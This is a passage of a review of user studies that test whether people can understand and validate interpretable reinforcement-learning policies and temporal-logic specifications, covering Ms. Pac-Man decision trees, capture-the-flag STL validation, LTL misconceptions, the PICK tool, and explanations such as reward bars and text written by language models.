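### A Ms. Pac-Man tree with nameless features

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Participants saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, and a decision tree copied from a trained network. They had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and at the end asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

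The tree doesn't mention ghosts or pellets. Its inputs are 16 numbers into which a network has compressed the picture on the screen, and the paper acknowledges that these numbers have no explicit meaning. One path through the tree looks like this:

```
Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283?
└─ yes → Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729?
         └─ yes → Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608?
                  └─ yes → action 7
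```

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a test with the same design and 50 participants, and includes the four questions. In the second, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. All three numbers are below the thresholds above, so the answer is action 7. A person could answer this correctly without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man, and being an expert player would not help.

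The question fits this tree, which is odd because *ReShap* prints a different tree. Its worked example for Ms. Pac-Man checks features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds no higher than about 20, while the questions list features 2, 4 and 12, with values mostly in the thousands. The questions therefore probably date from the earlier study, and the 50 participants may include the original 30, so it would be unsafe to count them as 80 separate people.

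Both papers conclude that their method supports human understanding, but neither compared the tree with another format or with people who had no tree. *ReShap* reports the answers, times and trust ratings only in charts. Even perfect answers would show little more than that people trained in reinforcement learning can compare pairs of numbers.

The researchers also marked each answer against the tree's output, so they did not measure how well people could predict the original network. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but measured fidelity and reward on the full trees.

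*ReShap* tested only its Ms. Pac-Man tree with human participants. Its tree for landing a spacecraft would be much better suited to a test with experts, because the features are physical quantities such as height, speed and angle. In one example, the tree checks how fast the craft is descending and how fast it is turning, then fires the main engine. A pilot could say whether that is sensible at that speed.

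### What an open-book test measures

In all of these experiments, participants answered questions with the policy in front of them, and the policy contained every answer. The experiments therefore measure whether people can find the right line and read it correctly. The form of the policy affects this skill, but a person can have it without remembering any of the rules a minute later. Keil's warning that people credit themselves with knowledge they are reading off the object in front of them applies here. None of these studies ran the easy check of letting participants study the policy, taking it away, and then asking the same questions.

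The driving study is the most demanding of them because participants saw a moving scene instead of a list of values. They had to judge which car was close and which lane was free before they could apply a rule. In the closed-loop formula, this means they had to extract the features (φ) as well as apply the policy (π). One participant said that the tree helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision, and the 2022 paper confirms that the nearest car was the most important factor. This is some evidence that reading a policy can change what people look at, which might still be useful when they can no longer see the rules.

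However, participants can more easily answer without reading the explanation when the scene is familiar. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose driving because most people already have expectations about how to drive properly. In ordinary traffic, a participant could often guess the car's next move from those expectations, and one admitted to doing so, preferring first impressions from the video to the detailed text. Clips in which the policy does something a sensible driver would not do would distinguish participants who read the explanation from those who guessed, and these are also the cases in which an overseer most needs to be right.

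None of the studies set out to find strange states. Silva and colleagues used "sample" states, and the SILVER and *ReShap* papers describe theirs as representative. Participants who can see the rules can look up a strange state as easily as a normal one, so adding a few would not have made the tracing tasks much harder. Strange states become a serious test when part of the description is missing or false. For example, a participant might be given a cart-pole state in which the reading for the pole's angle has frozen, and be asked what the policy will do and whether the reading is believable.

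The participants were also very different from the people who would have to approve or supervise these systems. The study whose participants had the most relevant experience used drivers and passengers from an online marketplace, who spent about 18 minutes on the whole survey. Tambwekar and Gombolay note that participants may not have felt that anything was at stake, and that people might come to prefer a different format after longer use. A doctor would have more time to learn a treatment policy and would face much more serious consequences for misreading it, so the results could change in either direction.

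Finally, no participant had to predict a policy's long-term outcome, such as whether the pole would still be standing twenty steps later or whether Ms. Pac-Man would survive. The driving study went slightly further than the other tests by asking for a short sequence of actions instead of a single one. Long-term outcomes matter because people could quickly trace the lists that Silva and colleagues trained, and rate them highly, without learning that the lists performed worse than the trees.

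### The case for such a modest test

The best defence of these experiments is that they test a minimum requirement for predicting outcomes from a policy's rules. Advocates of readable policies promise that people will be able to make such predictions. Doing so means repeatedly working out the next action and the situation it leads to, and someone who gets the first action wrong with the rules in front of them has little hope of getting the twentieth right. The requirement doesn't apply to predictions made in other ways, since the caretaker in the office foresaw the cold Mondays without knowing any rules.

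Applying rules to a given situation is a minimal test of understanding, so it is most informative when people fail it. In the driving study, a short set of if-else statements confused and discouraged some participants, although a programmer would consider such code about as readable as anything can be. Researchers who had only counted lines or timed the code would have missed this. If a hospital's nurses cannot apply a treatment rule to a patient's chart with the rule in front of them, the hospital learns with little effort that there is no point in testing whether they can foresee the rule's effects over a week.

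Silva and colleagues also had in mind a use for which the test is nearly sufficient. They point out that operators in safety-critical work must often follow procedures step by step, and cite research on surgical checklists. A person who carries out a policy by hand mostly needs to apply it correctly to each situation. Someone else still has to decide whether the procedure is a good one, and a harder test is needed to check that person's understanding.

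The driving study could have included such an experiment using its two opening videos. The same policy crashed in one and reached the finish line in the other. The researchers could have stopped each video halfway, given participants the tree, and asked them which car was about to crash.

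## Experiments in which people judge everything a set of rules permits

Validating a policy requires asking which states might cause trouble, which people never have to do when they trace the policy from one given state. Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested people's ability to find such states by having them judge whether a set of rules could ever let a robot lose a simple game. The rules were specifications rather than policies, so they ruled out some trajectories without fixing the robot's moves, and participants had to judge every trajectory the rules allowed.

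### What makes a specification valid

The researchers wrote the rules in **signal temporal logic** (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Two of its operators are G, short for "globally", and F, short for "finally". Here are two formulas for the office heater, where T is the room temperature and the steps count quarter-hours from seven in the morning:

G[4,8] (T ≥ 20)

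F[4,8] (T ≥ 20)

The first formula means that the room is at least 20 °C at every step from 4 to 8 (eight o'clock to nine), and the second that it is at least 20 °C at one or more of those steps. A room that is 20 °C at eight but colder by quarter past satisfies only the second.

Operators can also be nested. F[4,8] (G[0,4] (T ≥ 20)) means that the temperature stays at or above 20 for a full hour, starting at some moment between eight and nine. The inner window starts at that moment, so the hour may end as late as ten.

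In the first experiment's version of capture the flag, a blue team on a grid wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into the red team, which never moves. A specification is valid if every plan that satisfies it wins. Suppose the rules require a blue robot to reach the flag within ten steps and always stay clear of red. Many plans that obey these rules win, but the robot could also obey them by walking to the flag and staying there. The specification is invalid because it doesn't require the robot to go home.

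### Less than half right

Siu, Leahy and Mann recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. Participants learned the game and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 pairs of a specification and a starting position, drawn at random from 60. They could answer valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the rules, or invalid because the rules allow blue to lose, and they rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct judgement, and the best score earned another $25.

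They saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and English text with each condition on its own line and indents to show which conditions belonged together.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" could have expected to score about 50%.

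Many participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong far more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Mistakes of the second kind matter most to someone approving a system, because they mean approving a dangerous set of rules.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is tempting when most of the plans that a specification allows lead to a win. If 95 of every 100 do, a person who imagines one at random has a 95% chance of picturing a win, and a person who imagines five has about a 77% chance of picturing only wins. As the rules improve, bad plans become rarer and harder to find this way.

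The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Since the text version translated every symbol into English, unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the poor results. Longer and more deeply nested formulas didn't produce significantly worse results, but none had more than 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

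People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Thirteen participants had a familiarity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, after the researchers lowered any self-rating that the participant's own explanation didn't support. These 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong, so asking them how sure they were would not have shown which answers to check. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

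### Claims of interpretability without readers

Siu and colleagues also checked how often researchers had tested specifications on people. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support of their approach, but none built that research into its method. Nobody except the papers' own authors had been asked to interpret a formula.

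Some of the formulas are short but still obscure. Siu and colleagues quote one that a program learned from data. In English, it means that either (1) *z* stays below 1.69 from step 470 to step 491 and the speed *v* stays at or above 3.31 from step 473 to step 490, or (2) *z* does not stay below 1.69 and *y* drops below 10.54 at some point between steps 473 and 491. The translation is exact, but a reader still has to work out what movement it describes and whether that movement is safe.

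Siu's explanation is that researchers mistake a precise meaning for one that is easy for people to understand. An STL formula has exactly one meaning, so a computer can check it, but that doesn't make the meaning easy to see.

Similar claims continue to appear. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns STL formulas from measurements of wireless networks and describes them as specifications that operators can "validate, understand, and act upon". Its main results are about how accurately the formulas classify network data and how compact they are. It also suggests that language models could write explanations of the formulas to make them easier for operators to understand.

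### Making people show their work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, the classroom practice of having students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 people and used a simpler game, in which the robot wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The formulas were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

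A control group only gave judgements. Two other groups had to draw trajectories on the grid before answering. They could call a specification valid only after drawing three trajectories that obeyed it and won, and invalid after drawing one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, a program checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the rules, while the other group got no such feedback.

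| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent and brought no clear benefit.

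The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because each group's average comes from only 13 to 15 people. The averages exclude four participants who thought aloud during the task and eight who the researchers judged had given up. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives a range for the effect of drawing with feedback, from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. Even with a gain of 16 points, people would still be wrong about one specification in five.

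The trajectories show where people's reasoning failed. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the specification, so some participants had misread or ignored the rules. But reading the rules correctly was not enough to answer correctly. Trajectories that obeyed the specification tended to come with correct answers when it was valid, but with wrong answers when it was invalid.

A likely reason is that people who drew three winning trajectories for an invalid specification followed its rules but didn't look for a trajectory that followed the same rules and lost. The task may have encouraged this, since Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples can focus people too much on part of what the rules allow.

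One participant described a better approach: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the target in time. This turns validation into a search for a counterexample, similar to what a solver does when it checks a decision tree.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Accuracy of 65% looks like a large improvement on 45%, but the second experiment offered two answers instead of three. One way to allow for this is to measure how far people got from chance towards a perfect score:

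(accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

This gives (45 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 18%, for the first experiment and (65 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 30%, for the second. The gap is smaller on this scale, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair. A person who realised that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason was marked wrong in the first experiment and would have been marked right in the second. The experiments also used different games and formulas, and only the second excluded people who had given up.

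The second experiment also did not reproduce the bias towards answering "valid". People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The smaller sample or the simpler choice of answers could explain this. Either way, the evidence that people are poor at this kind of validation is stronger than the evidence for the bias.

Some support for the bias comes from data that other researchers had collected on the simpler question of whether a single sequence of states satisfies a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that correct ones significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one round, in which students judged sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

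### Misreading a single formula

Those data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is an older relative of STL in which statements such as "the red light is on" are either true or false at each step. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed, even though the audience knew something about the subject.

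Over two years, they tested three groups of students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. When participants translated formulas into English, the students got about 23% wrong and the researchers 15%. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers. The student figures exclude the first group, whose answers mainly helped to design the questions.

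Many of the mistakes came from a few consistent misreadings. For example, in LTL, "the pump runs until the tank is full" guarantees that the tank will become full at some point. Half of the 57 students in the second group missed a guarantee of this sort, as did 9 of the 11 in the last group. Some people also assumed that the pump has to stop once the tank is full. The formula doesn't require that, so a specification could allow an overflow that its reader thought was ruled out.

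People also read an "always" into formulas that didn't contain one. Someone might read "if the sensor fails, the pump stops" as a rule for all time, but without a G ("always") in front, the formula applies only to the first step. This mistake is easy to make because people who state a rule in everyday English usually mean it to hold from then on.

Experts also made mistakes in a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 people, mostly attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic. They made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their English descriptions, but in only 8% of their judgements about whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Some of the questions dealt with a variant of LTL for sequences that end, which even specialists may use less often.

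Psychologists and computer scientists had found comparable problems in the 1990s with Z, a notation for describing what a program should do. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, report experiments with 120 people who had some training in Z and in logical deduction. In one experiment on if-then rules, participants correctly answered 98% of the questions that required applying a rule forwards, inferring q from "if p then q" and p. People take the same step when they look up an action in a list of rules.

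Participants had more trouble with other steps. One rule stated that if the coolant in a nuclear reactor is above the maximum temperature, the status report is not "OK". A report that is not "OK" doesn't show that the coolant is too hot, because the report could have another cause. Participants got 85% of the questions of this type right overall, but on some versions up to 45% drew the invalid conclusion.

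Experience with Z helped people answer correctly. Vinter and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the chance of a correct answer from a person's expertise, the type of inference and whether the material is realistic. It gives about 96% for an expert reasoning backwards about a missile system, from "not q" to "not p", and about 43% for a novice who faces the tempting but invalid conclusion in abstract material about shapes and colours. Expertise was the most useful of the three factors, although the formula accounted for only 18% of the variation in answers.

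People have particular trouble with rules that leave cases out. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students towards the end of a course on Z. The students answered correctly 89% of the time on the meaning of symbols, 79% on if-then statements, and 63% on operations whose descriptions did not cover every situation. The researchers took the results as a sign that the students knew Z well enough for the rest of the study. The 63% figure is the most relevant to an expert who must approve a policy, because unexpected conditions are often ones that the rules don't mention.

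### Whether the results apply to policies and experts

The results don't directly measure how well people understand readable policies. In a predictable environment, a policy usually produces a single trajectory from each starting point, which a reader can follow step by step. A specification doesn't supply a trajectory, so its reader has to come up with one. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that validation is unusually demanding because people have to foresee every consequence of the rules.

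The difference is smaller when the surroundings are unpredictable. Someone approving the water tank's one-line rule still has to think of a pattern of demand that empties the tank. The robot's behaviour can vary in the game, and the town's demand can vary here, but in both cases people can go wrong by imagining only a few ordinary trajectories.

The game was also very artificial. Hurley and colleagues chose it because they needed a goal simple enough to determine the right answers objectively. They argue that if people can't validate such a simple intention, they will probably do worse on harder tasks. That doesn't necessarily follow, because although real tasks are more complicated, the people doing them have more time, know what usually goes wrong, and have more to lose. Siu and colleagues note that their participants earned money for correct answers, whereas a real validator may lose a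 job or cause an accident by giving a wrong one.

Participants had only one session to learn the notation and the task. Most studies that find strong benefits from active learning last a semester or more, so Hurley and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment over several sessions. More training would probably help, judging by the effect of experience with Z. But the researchers who knew LTL still mistranslated more than a quarter of the English sentences, and the 13 people who knew formal methods gained more confidence than accuracy. Siu and colleagues point out that courses in formal methods teach people to construct rules but give them little practice in breaking them. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers.

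For doctors and engineers, the most important objection is that knowing logic is different from knowing a domain. Nobody in either experiment was an expert in the game, because the researchers had invented it. A power-grid dispatcher who reads a rule about line loads may remember a storm that took out two lines at once, and training in logic would not supply that memory. Hurley and colleagues agree that people familiar with the task would be more useful participants.

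The Z experiments are the best available evidence, and they suggest that familiar material can both help and mislead. With if-then rules, people answered 90% of questions correctly when the material was realistic and 79% when it was abstract. But on many tasks in the other experiments, the abstract group did better. Vinter and colleagues also saw signs of belief bias, in which people accept a conclusion because it is plausible rather than because it follows. An engineer who knows that overheating usually causes a bad status report might be especially quick to draw the wrong conclusion about the reactor. The participants knew computing rather than reactors, so we don't know how a reactor engineer would have answered.

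### Showing people the cases instead of the rules

Siu said that researchers needed to put much more work into how people see and use formal specifications, but that the results were no reason to abandon them. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the rules, and asking people which of several specifications is valid, because people then have less opportunity to simply approve the one in front of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could generate edge cases, which are trajectories that obey the rules but may not do what people want.

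STL makes one version of this easy because it can give each trajectory a score, called its robustness, that measures the margin by which it satisfies a formula. The score for G[4,8] (T ≥ 20) is the smallest value of T − 20 in the window, and the score for the version with F is the largest. Suppose the temperatures from eight to nine o'clock are 15, 15, 16, 18 and 20.1 °C. They satisfy the F formula with a score of only 0.1. A program that searched for trajectories with low positive scores could find this one and show it to the building manager, who would see at once that the formula allows almost an hour of cold.

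But a trajectory with a low score is close to breaking the written rule, not necessarily close to what people would reject. A room that stays at 35 °C all morning satisfies both formulas with a score of 15. The program would treat it as one of the safest cases, because nobody had written a rule about excessive heat.

*SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that uses these scores to choose which runs of a simulated robot are worth watching. In its case studies, researchers learned things from watching a few runs selected by score that they had not learned from the success rate. The tool examines runs of an existing policy, whereas the capture-the-flag participants had to judge trajectories that a specification merely allowed. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes another approach, in which language models explain which part of a formula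 corresponds to which part of the original requirement. The paper also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. Nobody seems to have repeated the capture-the-flag experiments with automatically generated edge cases yet.

The closest test is in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, PICK, takes an English description of what someone wants and several candidate rules that might express it. It finds cases that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the person accepts or rejects each one. If the building manager wanted the office warm from eight to nine, for example, such a tool could compare the formulas with G and F. It might show a room that is warm at eight and cold by quarter past. The manager would reject this case, which would count against the formula with F. The formula with G would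 gain support only when the manager accepted a case that it allows.

In experiments with 50 people per group, all with programming experience, PICK helped on some problems and made no significant difference on others. On a problem about who may open or edit accounting documents, 40% of the people who read the candidate policies and chose one were right, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged cases with PICK. Another problem asked for a pattern that matches valid dates, and none of the candidates was correct. Of the people who read the candidates, 26% realised this and 64% chose a faulty one. With PICK, 66% to 70% rejected them all. Letting people see the candidate rules while they judged cases made no significant difference.

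Fifty people with no assumed knowledge of LTL also used PICK on three LTL problems and reached the right formula 56% of the time. In the two earlier studies of LTL misconceptions, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison is loose because the PICK users judged pictures of coloured lights, while the others wrote formulas. PICK's advantage was also significant on only one of the three problems.

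This approach still needs the rules, because the tool can find a revealing case only by having a computer reason about the rules. People no longer have to imagine the case themselves, which so many participants failed to do at capture the flag. But PICK helps with this only where the candidates differ. Both heater formulas allow a room at 35 °C, so comparing them would not lead the tool to show the manager a morning that hot, and the manager would have to think of it unaided.

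## Experiments with explanations other than the rules

People can also learn about a policy without reading any rules, as the office caretaker did by experiencing cold Mondays. Researchers have tried telling people a policy's goal, its expected reward, the effects of its actions and its behaviour in similar situations. Most of the policies in these experiments are neural networks that play games, so participants could not have traced the policies' rules anyway. Such experiments are still uncommon. A survey by Stephanie Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

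### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. A third earned points for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers then showed 100 people a state from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals that agent had. Everybody answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, and rated how well they understood the agent's goal from 1 to 5.

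| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past situation | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The screen, with the areas that most influence the next action highlighted | 22.5% | 3.23 |

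Guessing would give 25%. The result for expected rewards is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to die had negative expected rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus signs, and 50.5% identified it correctly. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The result for next-action sentences had a similar problem. Participants were right 46.5% of the time when the goal was survival, but they also chose survival more often than any other answer, and they averaged about 23% on the other goals.

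With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. For example, if the map highlights a ghost, a person might conclude that the agent is hunting it when the agent is running away.

The video did best, although nearly half the answers were still wrong. It was the only explanation that showed an agent playing, and no group watched an ordinary clip of the game for comparison. The advantage may therefore come from watching an agent play, which is also how the instructors at NATS judged their prototypes. Participants only had to recognise the agent's goal, not predict its next move or whether it would succeed.

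People rated their understanding almost as high with the next-action sentence as with the video, even though they did little better than guess with the sentence. Confidence in an answer predicted accuracy only with the video, where 60% of "very confident" answers were right, compared with 31% of "unconfident" ones. With the next-action sentence, the figures were 21% and 29%.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

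People can learn to describe an agent well and still be unable to predict what it will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of several objects. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. After that, one group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither.

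Reward bars come from a method called reward decomposition, which splits the return that an agent expects from an action by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each term covers one type, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. In an invented example, attacking a fort might gain 80 points for damage to the enemy but lose 40 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank gains 50 and loses 5. The agent attacks the tank, since 45 is more than 40, and the bars show that it didn't choose the fort because of the danger to friends.

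At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its choices, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, but those who had seen only one did not.

No group's predictions showed any sign of improving over the 14 decisions. Accuracy varied mainly with the decision. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the control group were right, so an explanation could add little. At others, the agent did something that people found counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and every group did no better than guessing. At three decisions, the group that had seen both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some people who had seen both tried to take account of everything, and their group ran out of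 time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

A likely reason for the gap is that a good description can be too general to predict what the agent will do in a particular case. Many participants wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score. This is true, but working out which target will bring the highest score still means weighing several kinds of reward for each one. The building manager had a similar problem with the cold Mondays, though the manager knew the rules and these participants knew the aims.

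The reward bars did help a few people notice a fault that the agent's behaviour concealed. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative. Yet the bars showed that it predicted heavy losses from harming friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies. During training the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included such accidents after the random actions stopped. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars. An expert who has to approve a policy would want to know about such a fault, but a test of action prediction does not measure whether people find it.

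### Causes and the actions they make possible

A causal explanation links an action to its effects, and through them to the agent's goal. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent might train soldiers to enlarge its army, and so destroy more of the enemy's buildings. A distal explanation adds a later action that the current one makes possible, for example that the agent trains soldiers so that it can attack. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* took this idea from a preliminary study in which 30 people wrote explanations of agents' behaviour and often mentioned future actions. Its method generates such explanations automatically, using a small decision tree to find the reason for the current action, a causal graph to remove irrelevant conditions, and a neural network to predict the later action.

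In the main experiment, 90 people watched clips of agents and could ask why an agent had or hadn't done something. They then answered questions about new clips, choosing from three actions or "I don't know". Their average accuracy was:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper prints both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
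| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations led to significantly better answers than no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the third, where participants instead had to say what they themselves would do next to help the agent. The largest gain in the table comes from this scenario, so it is evidence about cooperating with an agent rather than predicting its behaviour. Causal explanations alone led to significantly better answers than no explanation in only one scenario, and only on one of the two statistical tests.

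*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict outcomes rather than actions. Each had played such games for more than seven years. The researchers' program replays games and estimates how a change in one quantity, such as the number of barracks, affects another while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow between two quantities if nearly all its estimates agree on the direction of the effect. Participants looked at a state of the game and chose from a list what would happen a few steps later.

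In a study that Zhang and colleagues call exploratory, experienced players correctly predicted the outcome in 8 of 8 cases with a causal graph and in 4 of 8 without one. If each player answered one question in each condition, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. The graph was also not the only difference between the conditions, because people without it could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature mattered. Still, the study is valuable because few others test outcome prediction with experienced people.

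Experience with strategy games did not always make the graph easy to read. One expert struggled to understand two arrows showing that heavy units reduce the number of ranged units and vice versa. The experimenter had to explain that the agent was trading one kind of unit off against the other.

### One fact to remember

Explanations may transfer better to new situations when they give people less to remember. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of explanation with an agent that had to get around obstacles to reach a green square. Participants had to predict whether the agent would go up or down, without knowing which of the coloured shapes on the way were dangerous.

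To explain a choice, the program compares the agent's route with the one the user expected. Each source of reward has an extra model that learns during training how strongly the source affects each state. If the main difference is danger, the program might write that the lower route passes near dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer". Other participants saw either a coloured map of expected reward or the average expected reward of the two routes, such as 9.85 and 9.69. These numbers are correct, but they don't show what makes one route better. A fourth group learned only which way the agent had gone.

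The researchers designed the first round so that everybody guessed wrong, then tested people on two new layouts. Of the people given experiential explanations, 86% predicted both correctly, compared with 67% of those given the average rewards, 63% of those given the map and 55% of those given no explanation. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 people.

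The task was also about as easy to learn as such a task can be, since a participant who remembered that blue was dangerous could predict both later choices. The researchers built another version for a much more complicated game, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools to dig for a diamond. They tested that version only by computer, so we don't know whether such explanations help when people have a dozen rewards to keep in mind.

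### Learning from examples

People learn about each other from examples, so examples are a natural way to teach a policy. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 39 people watched robots follow their best routes through small grids, then drew the whole route for grids they had not seen. In one task, a taxi delivered a package and was penalized for every move and for driving through mud. The mud appeared as plain yellow squares, so participants had to learn its penalty from the examples rather than from what they knew about mud. A common mistake was to underestimate this penalty and take a shortcut that the robot would avoid.

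Narayan borrowed two techniques from school teaching. One group practised by predicting routes and explaining their reasoning in writing. Another explained what was wrong with incorrect routes and corrected them. A control group only predicted routes. The groups' scores did not differ significantly in a test straight afterwards or in a second test, which 30 people took a day to a day and a half later. Narayan suggests in the abstract that the two techniques improved retention, because the control group's scores fell slightly between the tests while the other groups' rose. But the differences were well within the range of chance.

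The written answers are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about the costs and rewards behind the robot's choices, while others mainly copied earlier routes or repeated the instructions. The 15 generally drew better routes in both tests. This fits the idea that knowing what a policy trades off helps people predict it in new layouts, but the groups were small, and people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to think about costs anyway.

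Policy summaries select the examples automatically. A well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks out important moments using the agent's estimates of return, so, like VIPER, it can miss dangers that the agent wrongly rates as harmless. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that people preferred these summaries, but their confidence did not always match their assessments of the agents.

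Summaries are harder to make when several agents work together. In one study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks. They did better with a summary of the whole team than with a separate graph for each agent. The separate graphs highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks, but those sequences may not fit together. For example, if two agents can each open a door or carry a box, and each usually opens the door, someone reading the two graphs might expect both to open the door and neither to carry the box.

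### Explanations in a language model's words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tests whether better wording helps people use the same rules. The language model explains each move from a single path through the distilled decision tree. The task is a simulated search for disaster victims, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats people. The 29 participants, all from a university, watched part of a run and predicted the agent's next move, then predicted it again after seeing an explanation.

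The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4, so a person who had been right half the time would now be right about 80% of the time. The researchers also compared them with two other texts. One stated the same path through the tree in template sentences, and the other came from a language model that had seen only samples of the agent's behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times higher with the language model's version of the path than with the template, and 14 times higher than with the explanation from samples. If these ratios can be combined, people did worse with either of the other two texts than with no explanation, although the researchers did not set out to test this.

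The comparison with the template matters for readable policies because both texts came from the same rules. A path through the tree might show that one room is unexplored and another contains rubble. The language model can add that the engineer is probably heading for the unexplored room, which a person needs to know to predict the next move. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones a human expert wrote, though a study this small could easily miss a difference.

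Language models also make things up, or "hallucinate", but hallucinations in the explanations had no significant effect on people's predictions. An explanation can be wrong about a detail, such as what is in a distant room, and still be right about where the agent is going. The paper also concludes that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, which is plausible, but the data are too sparse to establish it. The margin of error on how well people's suspicions matched real hallucinations ranges from worse than chance to a strong ability to spot them.

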